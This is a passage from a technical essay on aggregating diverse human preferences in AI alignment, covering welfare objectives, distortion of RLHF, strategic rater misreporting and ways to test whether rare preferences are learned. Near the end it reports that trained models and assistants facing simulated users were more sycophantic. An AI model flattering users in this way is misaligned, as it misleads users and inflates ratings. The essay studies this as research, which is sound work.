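Demands that no policy can meet are harder to handle. Suppose the population also includes a few people with such a demand, who score 0.11 under A and 0.10 under B and C. Max-min now selects A to gain them 0.01, even though A leaves the 5% group at 0.20. One remedy is to compare each group's score with the best that any policy could achieve for it. If 0.11 is the most these people could get, B and C leave them only 0.01 short, so their low scores no longer count heavily against those policies.

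Another option is to maximise the average subject to a floor. If every group must score at least 0.35, the developer chooses C. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this with more realistic policies, under the assumption that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They summarise a policy by its impact $\psi$, a list of how much of each feature it delivers across all the decisions it makes. The welfare of person $n$ is then $\theta_n \cdot \psi$, where $\theta_n$ is her list of weights. The achievable impacts form a convex set, so the developer can solve

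$$\max_{\psi} \sum_n w_n\, \theta_n \cdot \psi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_g \cdot \psi \ge b_g \text{ for each protected group } g$$

with ordinary linear optimisation. Here $w_n$ is the priority given to person $n$ and $b_g$ is the floor for group $g$. Max-min protection is a special case. A floor makes the value judgment explicit, since somebody has to choose the number, and a floor of 0.45 would lead back to B.

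The data also limits the choice of objective. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but Nash welfare favours the first. One comparison per person can't distinguish them, because each response wins half the time. Two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions.

Changing the objective may make little difference in practice. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), people judged candidate statements the system had selected using average, Nash or egalitarian welfare. Only one comparison gave a result distinguishable from chance, and it was the opposite of what was expected, with candidates chosen for average welfare scoring higher on egalitarian welfare. The three rules can only produce different results if the candidates differ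 and the predicted scores are accurate. A developer with a poor policy A may do more good by looking for a policy like C than by debating $\rho$ at length.

### Does RLHF even maximise the average?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far training can fall short of the highest average utility. They define distortion as

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

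in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the available benefit.

The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that comparisons are unlimited in number, and that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, with her utility differences multiplied by a constant $\kappa$ (β in the paper). This constant measures how reliably people choose the response that is better for them. At $\kappa = 5$, someone whose utility is 1 for one response and 0 for the other chooses the better one 99.3% of the time.

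If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $\kappa = 5$. The proof uses a population with a rare, intense preference. Suppose about 2.5% of users get 1 from a particular answer and nothing from any other, while everyone else gets 0.01 from every answer except that one. The few vote for it almost every time, and the many vote against it only slightly more often than not, so every comparison splits evenly. The special answer has about 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but nothing in the votes identifies it.

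Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit exactly. It trains a policy that, on average, wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy allowed by the KL constraint, including the one with the highest average utility. The logistic curve differs from a straight line by only a limited factor over this range, so a policy that wins half its comparisons against the highest-utility policy can't have an average utility too far below it.

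RLHF does worse in theory. Gölz and colleagues find that, without a KL limit, its distortion is at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, and at most the square of the expression above. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$.

A small minority's preference can determine what everyone gets even when this lowers average utility. Let $\kappa = 5$, and suppose that 3% of users assign utility 1 to answer $b$ and 0 to answers $a$ and $c$, while the other 97% assign 1 to $c$, 0.2 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. If $c$ appears in the comparisons 150 times as often as either of the others, the scores of $a$ and $b$ depend mostly on how often they beat $c$. Since $b$ does so 3.6% of the time and $a$ only 3.2%, $b$ gets the higher score. Now suppose the reference model almost never writes $c$, and the KL limit stops the policy from learning to. Training then moves nearly all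 the probability to $b$, which gives an average utility of 0.03, although $a$ would have given 0.19.

The reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the original paper. It analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, in which the developer caps the scores. It attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the reference model writes. Let $B$ be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a response in these two sources. Distortion is roughly proportional to $\kappa B$ in what the reply calls a representative regime for the strength of the KL penalty. With no mismatch, it is proportional to $\kappa$, the best possible rate up to a constant.

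These results are consistent, because Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open and their exponential example needs a severe mismatch. The papers differ on what to expect in practice. The original presents Nash learning as the more robust method, while the reply's summary offers theoretical support for RLHF and calls the loss moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer who compares responses sampled from her own reference model is close to the matched case, but one who collects candidates from many other models, as ActiveUltraFeedback does, may not be. If some response is 1,000 times as common in the comparisons as in the reference model's output, $B$ is at least 6.9.

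Neither result protects a small group. Policy A has the highest average of the three in the table, so choosing it gives a distortion of 1 but still leaves 5% of users at 0.20.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measures distortion separately for each group, against the best single policy for that group. Its method keeps a candidate policy for every group, mixes the candidates for the groups a user belongs to, and adjusts them after each comparison. In a test using simulated votes and 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with this method, 1.12 when a coffee was picked at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning applied to everyone. Nash learning therefore left its worst-served group worse off than random choice did.

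The groups were broad, such as people with children or people who work from home. The guarantee is weak for a rare group. One example has four responses, six groups and the KL limit from the coffee test. Even if a million users each vote once on the same prompt, the bound still allows some other policy to win 73% of the comparisons for a group that makes up 1% of users. This is a worst-case figure, but no developer collects a million votes on one prompt.

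### Preferences that do harm

All three objectives count a gain even if it comes from hurting someone else. Suppose a few users want help harassing their former partners and the assistant refuses. Their scores will be close to zero, and max-min training would push the assistant towards helping them. A developer can't rely on other people's interests to outweigh such a demand, so she has to exclude it before applying any objective. Limits on harm, like those of Wojtowicz and colleagues, also help, but only if the calculation includes the victims, who may never have used the assistant.

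Harm to the user herself is less clear-cut. The user who asked for recipes without nutrition figures because of her eating disorder might ask for calorie counts on a bad evening. She made her earlier request to guard against such moments, so the assistant has a strong reason to honor it and could remind her of it before doing anything else. But a patient on a medically supervised diet might send the same message and need the figures. Developers tend to judge what is harmful by thinking of typical users, so people with unusual needs are more likely to be refused for reasons that don't apply to them.

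### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Averaging the scores in the table assumes that 0.20 means the same thing for both groups. If the 5% group's scores were all twice as large, C would have the highest average instead of A. The right scale is hard to determine from preference data. Freedman (2026) notes in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that the size of a person's weights in a Bradley-Terry model also represents how consistently she chooses. A large score gap may therefore mean that she has a lot at stake or just that she chooses consistently. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the same range of utilities and the same $\kappa$ for everyone.

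Each objective depends on a different part of the scale. Averaging needs a common unit, but adding a constant to one group's scores doesn't affect the choice. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that multiplying one party's utilities by a constant doesn't change the choice under Nash welfare, which helps when nobody knows the right unit. However, adding 1 to the 5% group's scores would make A best by average log, so the developer needs to know what counts as zero. Max-min needs comparable levels, so rescaling or shifting one group's scores can change its result.

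A developer can partly avoid these problems by measuring something concrete, such as whether a user completed her task. This works better for access and safety than for taste, but access and safety should probably take priority anyway.

### When raters know the rule

People who know how a developer will combine their answers may have a reason to lie. Under the average, members of the 5% group could report that C is worth 0.60 to them instead of 0.40, and the developer would switch from A to C. Under max-min, the other 95% could claim that B is worth only 0.35 to them. The developer would then switch from B to C, which would have the highest minimum, and the 95% group's true score would rise from 0.60 to 0.88.

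*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing methods, including *MaxMin-RLHF*, reward this kind of misreporting. Under one method that maximises average welfare, a single dishonest rater can ruin the policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

They also prove that, with $k$ raters, any method that never rewards lying can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best average welfare. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

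Wojtowicz and colleagues study a fairer version of the first kind, random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and adopts the policy she likes best. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's answer matters only when she is picked. In the example, the developer would adopt A 95% of the time and B 5%. The large group would average 0.885 and the small group 0.215. Using this rule to remove the incentive to lie, instead of adopting C, would raise the large group's average by 0.005 and lower the small group's by 0.185.

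Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that fits a reward model to each rater and takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature. Exaggeration barely moves a median, and under some further assumptions the incentive to lie shrinks as raters supply more comparisons. But a small group's honest preferences may also have no effect on the median. If 95% of raters put no weight on plain layout, the median weight is zero, even if the other 5% care about it strongly.

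*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) observes that raters have less incentive to misreport their preferences when they don't know each other's preferences or the rule for combining their answers, but a developer can't count on their ignorance. Personalisation is a more dependable defence, because a user whose answers affect only her own assistant mostly hurts herself by lying.

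### Letting the affected people decide

A developer could leave the choice to the people it affects. Freedman's pipeline does this with a jury of personal reward models:

1. It learns a reward basis and a set of weights for each person.
2. For each prompt, a language model writes several different answers. Every juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. As values change, the developer collects a few comparisons from new people, fits their weights and adds them to the jury.

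Anyone can inspect the rankings and see why an answer won, which is impossible with a single pooled score. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result. This method repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place rankings.

She tested the idea on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, using moral values that she specified by hand. Juries of 30 voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules usually produced the same winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On the other two, the rules that count first-place votes usually chose one answer, and Borda and Copeland chose another. The test was tiny, but it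 suggests that the voting rule matters most when people disagree.

A random jury of 30 has a 21% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Reserved seats would fix that, but ranked votes would still leave out how strongly people prefer one policy to another. In the earlier example, the large group ranks the policies A, C, B and the small group ranks them B, C, A. All four voting rules choose A, even though the large group would barely notice the difference between A and C.

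People could instead vote on the minimum for every group before anyone knows which prompts will put them in the minority. Someone might readily accept a minimum of 0.35, even if she would lose 0.02 on questions about layout, if it also protected her when she asked about a rare illness.

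## How can one tell that a rare preference has been learned?

A developer has to test the model separately on the people who hold the preference, or on the prompts where it matters. Suppose a reward model predicts 75% of choices correctly for most users but only 40% for a minority of 2%. Its average accuracy is 0.98 × 75% + 0.02 × 40% = 74.3%. Raising accuracy for the minority to 75% would increase the average by only 0.7 points.

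If the developer tested the old and new models on separate random samples, she would need about 30,000 comparisons per model for a gain of 0.7 points to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. If she tested only the minority, the gain would be 35 points, and about 14 comparisons per model would be enough.

### Measures that keep the minority visible

The table shows how several measures would respond to that repair if the developer knew every user's accuracy exactly.

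| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all comparisons | 74.3% | 75% |
| Average of the two groups' accuracies | 57.5% | 75% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 40% | 75% |
| Tail score (lowest tenth of users) | 68% | 75% |
| Share of users with accuracy below 50% | 2% | 0% |

Worst-group accuracy changes the most, but the developer has to know who belongs to the group. The tail score doesn't require knowing this, though in this example four-fifths of the people in the lowest tenth are ordinary users. The last row comes from measuring each user's accuracy separately, which requires many test comparisons per user. For a preference that matters only on unusual prompts, the group is a set of prompts, such as questions about drug interactions.

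Low accuracy for a group, like high training loss, may only mean that the group's own votes are split. Xu and colleagues suggest a measure called "minority regret", which accounts for this by comparing a model's result for a group with that of the best model for that group alone.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model gets the size of a minority right. A developer can check this by comparing the predicted split of opinion with the real one. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people choose three answers in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, although the model has dropped the third answer entirely. The KL divergence from the people's distribution to the model's would reveal the omission, because it would be infinite.

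Even a model that matches overall preferences perfectly can be wrong about the groups within them. In another of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. It gets the overall 50–50 split exactly right and is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

### How much a small test can show

With 50 test comparisons, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/50}$, or about 7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so the model could be worse than guessing or as good for this group as for everyone else. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side takes about 370 comparisons.

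That calculation treats the comparisons as independent. If five people supply ten each, one unusual person affects a fifth of the result. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person, the interval widens to 41–79%. Recruiting new members therefore usually adds more information than asking the same people more questions, as is also true when collecting training data.

Choosing the worst group after seeing the results exaggerates its disadvantage, as it can in max-min training, and may make a useless remedy look effective. If 20 groups all have a true accuracy of 75% and the developer tests each on 50 comparisons, the lowest result will be about 63% on average. If she then retrains the model to help that group and tests it on new comparisons, accuracy will probably return to about 75% even if the retraining did nothing, and she would credit the retraining with a gain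 of 12 points.

She can avoid this bias by naming the groups before looking at the results. If she hasn't, she can use half the test data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy. Similarly, for the tail score, she can use half of each user's comparisons to find the lowest-scoring tenth of users and the other half to calculate the score.

### Who is in the data?

Two of the main public datasets contain real people's judgments of AI responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a participant's profile and includes census-representative samples from the UK and the US. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a larger dataset in five languages. The table below also lists OpinionQA, the American survey data that Ding and colleagues used.

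PersonalLLM and PERSONA use simulated users. PersonalLLM (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) builds its users from existing reward models because language models given short descriptions of people had more uniform preferences than real people do. PERSONA uses descriptions of this kind that combine demographic details with personal quirks.

| Dataset | Who the users are | Choices from each | Rare preferences |
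|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Median of 19 | Real, but unlabelled |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Median of 67 | Real, but unlabelled |
| OpinionQA | US survey respondents | Survey answers, not comparisons of responses | Real minority opinions |
| PersonalLLM | Mixtures of reward models | Set by the experimenter | Constructed |
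| PERSONA | Synthetic profiles | Set by the experimenter | Constructed |

A preference held by 1% of people would be held by about 15 people in PRISM and 36 in Community Alignment. If each person made the median number of choices for their dataset, these groups would supply roughly 285 and 2,400 choices. If the preference affected one choice in 20, it would affect about 14 choices in PRISM and 120 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment also has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, but a panel of ten has an 82% chance of including nobody from a 2% minority.

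Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment labels the people who hold a rare preference, but a developer could look for them using what people wrote. PRISM's participants described how they wanted an AI to behave, and Community Alignment's raters explained 44% of their choices. The developer could, for example, select everyone who mentioned a screen reader. Doing so before checking the model's accuracy would also avoid the bias that comes from choosing groups after seeing the results.

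The responses on offer limit what a test can reveal. PRISM's organisers told the models to keep responses under 50 words (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026), so the data reveal little about who wants long explanations. Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit on values when they had 21 language models answer everyday prompts and checked sets of four responses from each model. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values, although many of the 15,000 people they surveyed preferred such responses. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and Community Alignment uses this technique.

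When a language model labelled PRISM's original responses according to one set of values, models fine-tuned on those labels beat their starting versions only about half the time. They won about 70–90% of the time when the labelled responses to the same prompts were more varied. These values are common, so candidate sets probably omit responses that reflect rarer preferences even more often.

The way simulated data is built can exclude rare preferences. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) created the Roleplay personas that Ding and colleagues later used. They added details to each persona until a language model labelled that persona's preferences consistently. This cut the average entropy of a label from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly a change from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. They also regenerated data when users disagreed with one another too much. Both steps make preferences easier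 to learn, but the second could remove the simulated users whose preferences conflict most with everyone else's.

### Do simulated users choose as people do?

Kirk and colleagues compared simulated users with the people they simulated. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants returned to talk with four models side by side and rank them without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile that included demographics, personal values and wishes for AI behavior. It ranked the models after either reading the participant's actual conversations or having its own conversations with the models.

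The table shows how well the simulated rankings matched the real ones. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Source of the ranking | Correct favourite | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulated user, person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

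The last row compares each person's ranking with the scores they gave the same models in the same session. Because people aren't fully consistent, this gives a realistic ceiling. The simulated users that held their own conversations scored far below that ceiling. When participants picked a favourite after one message, the most popular model won 31.8% of the time, so always predicting that model would probably have worked about as well as simulating each person.

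Yet the overall popularity of the models in the simulations correlated with their real popularity at 0.98 or higher. That correlation is based on only four models, but it suggests that simulations can identify a generally better model. They are much less reliable for finding out what an unusual person wants.

The simulated users' conversations also varied much less from person to person than the real ones, especially on emotional wellbeing. Simulated users tended to discuss familiar topics such as universal basic income, while real participants also raised abortion, immigration and recent events. Although the models were listed in random order, the simulated users with their own conversations ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2%. Real participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. A developer who found a small group of simulated users who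 disagreed with the rest would first have to rule out the order of the models as the cause.

The assistants were also more sycophantic and much more opinionated with simulated users than with real ones, so a test on simulated users partly measures behavior that real users wouldn't see.

Kirk and colleagues used a simple method and a model that is now old, and they note that newer methods train simulators to match individuals. Better simulators may close part of the gap, but they would still need a profile with some evidence of the rare preference.

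### Tests of personalised training on real people

Singh and colleagues tested whether training on synthetic users helps real ones. Their method, few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), trains a language model to read a few of a user's comparisons and adapt its answers. Fifty people first labelled some pairs of answers, then chose between a personalised answer and a baseline answer on 11 new questions. They preferred the personalised answer to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to one from a model fine-tuned on varied example answers 72.3% of the time.

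With simulated users, the method won 82.6% of comparisons with the original model. The win rate with real people was lower, at 68%, which isn't surprising because the automated judging followed much the same procedure that had labelled the training data. The significance test for the human result treated every answer as independent, though each person gave several. Even if each person counted only once, the standard error would be about 7 points, so 68% would still be good evidence of a benefit.

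The human test is weaker evidence for personalisation itself because it had no baseline model given ordinary preference training without any user's comparisons. In the simulated test, such a model already beat the original 72.4% of the time. The questions concerned recommendations, such as travel, and the researchers deliberately avoided values. No one selected the 50 people for an unusual need, and a random sample of that size has a 36% chance of including nobody from a 2% minority.

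PRISM-X included the missing baseline. One of its models was trained with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM comparisons, and another with a personalised version of DPO that also learned a short code for each participant. It also tested the original Llama model and Llama models given a description of the user in the prompt.

| Model | Favourite after one message | Rating after conversation, compared with the original model |
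|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Personalisation added about 1.5 points on a 0-to-100 rating scale to the benefit of pooled training. Kirk and colleagues describe this gain as marginal, but the average doesn't show how it was distributed. Everyone might have gained 1.5 points, or 5% of people might have gained 30 while the rest gained nothing. In a sample of 530, a 2% minority is about 11 people, who would complete only 44 of these four-model trials between them.

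High ratings also don't prove that a model met anyone's particular needs. Both trained models wrote longer, more sycophantic answers, and participants gave higher ratings for both traits. The personalised model kept some of its advantage over the original after the researchers adjusted for length. The poor result for descriptions in the prompt was largely due to shorter answers, and may not apply to stronger models.

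### Predicting a preference and acting on it

Most of the accuracy figures so far measure whether a model can choose between two existing answers. But a user needs an assistant that writes suitable answers, and policy training can make such answers rare even when the reward model scores them correctly. The developer should therefore also count how often the assistant's own answers satisfy the rare preference.

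A change in those answers doesn't show that the preference has been learned either, because the assistant may overreact to a description of the user. Suppose 20% of a group want religious language in condolence messages. An assistant uses it in 5% of messages by default and in 60% when it knows the user belongs to the group. The default is off by 15 percentage points and the adapted version by 40, so adapting moved the assistant further from the group's preferences. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring the change in distance from people's actual preferences, and including questions that different groups answer in nearly the same way.

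### Planting a preference

In real data, nobody knows exactly how many people hold a rare preference or how strongly. A developer can get round this by planting one in an existing dataset and measuring how much of it training recovers:

1. Choose a feature that a program can detect, such as an answer with no tables or bullet points. Pick a random share $q$ of raters to hold the planted preference.
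2. Find the pairs in which only one response has the feature. On those pairs, replace the chosen raters' votes with new ones that favour the feature with probability $\sigma(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the intensity. Leave all other votes unchanged.
3. Train on the altered data. Repeat with $q$ at 20%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%, and with several values of $\lambda$.
4. Give the trained system a few comparisons from new users who hold the planted preference, then have it answer new prompts for them. Count how many answers have the feature.

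Recovery can then be defined as

$$R = \frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

where $s$ is the share of answers with the feature, $s_0$ is the share after training on the unaltered data, and $s_1$ is the share after training on data in which every rater holds the planted preference. If these shares are 62%, 40% and 95%, recovery is 22/55, or 40%. With 1,000 answers, the sampling error in $s$ adds a standard error of about 3 points to that figure. Variation between training runs could add more, so the developer should repeat the test with different random raters.

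The next table shows what to expect from the reward model before policy training. It assumes 200,000 comparisons, one in ten of which involves the feature. Planted raters have a preference intensity of 2.94, so they choose the feature 95% of the time, and all other raters are indifferent to it.

| Share of raters, $q$ | Relevant votes from planted raters | Standard error of a gap fitted to those votes | Share of the true gap in a pooled reward model |
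|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,000 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.15 | 3% |
| 1% | 200 | 0.32 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 20 | about 1 | 0.06% |

At 1%, the group's own votes are enough to estimate its preference fairly well, so a personalised method that recovers none of it is failing to use available information. At 0.1%, there is a 36% chance that all 20 votes agree, in which case they give no finite estimate, so failure may simply reflect a lack of data.

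The developer also needs two controls. First, she should check that answers for other users haven't changed. If they have, the method has imposed the minority's preference on everyone. Second, she should replace the planted votes with votes chosen by coin flip and check that the assistant doesn't adapt to those raters as if they shared a preference.

To test whether a method can learn how much a preference matters, a researcher would have to plant that preference in ratings or payments as well as in votes, because votes barely change as a strong preference gets stronger. To test a preference that everyone shares but that is rarely relevant, she could alter every rater's votes on one narrow topic and vary how often that topic appears.

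The closest existing experiment is the film-review test by Mukherjee and colleagues, but it supplied the group labels. A test with a planted preference could omit these labels, which most real datasets lack.

A planted preference follows a simpler rule than most real ones, so a method that recovers it well may still fail with real users. A method that passes should next be tested with people who have the need. In the running example, the developer could recruit 40 screen-reader users, adapt the assistant to a few comparisons from each, and have them complete tasks with both the adapted and unadapted assistants, without telling them which is which. Comparing the results would show whether the adaptation helps.
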